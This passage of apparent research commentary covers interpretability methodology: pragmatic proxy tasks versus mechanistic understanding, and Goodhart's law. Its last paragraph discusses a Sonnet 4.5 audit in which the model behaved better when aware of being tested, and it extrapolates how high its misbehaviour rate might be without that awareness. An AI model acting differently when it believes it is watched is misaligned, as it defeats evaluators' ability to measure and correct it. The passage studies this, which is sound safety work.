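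Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replies that mechanistic understanding can make it much easier to work out what is going on. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the pragmatic approach but warns that, by Goodhart's law, the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the goal it is meant to track.

The pragmatic test is better when the claim is about the task itself. If a developer wants to know whether an intervention reduces a behaviour on a representative set of prompts, they can measure the total effect and don't need a sensitivity parameter. A task score is less useful for predicting behaviour in situations the test doesn't cover, where an excluded mechanism may matter more.

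The Sonnet 4.5 audit post says that the intervention only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the 8% may still be too low. Suppose that awareness was the only reason for the original rate of zero, and that the rate rises in proportion to the share of awareness removed. The rate without any awareness would then be 16% if the intervention removed half of it, and 32% if it removed a quarter.
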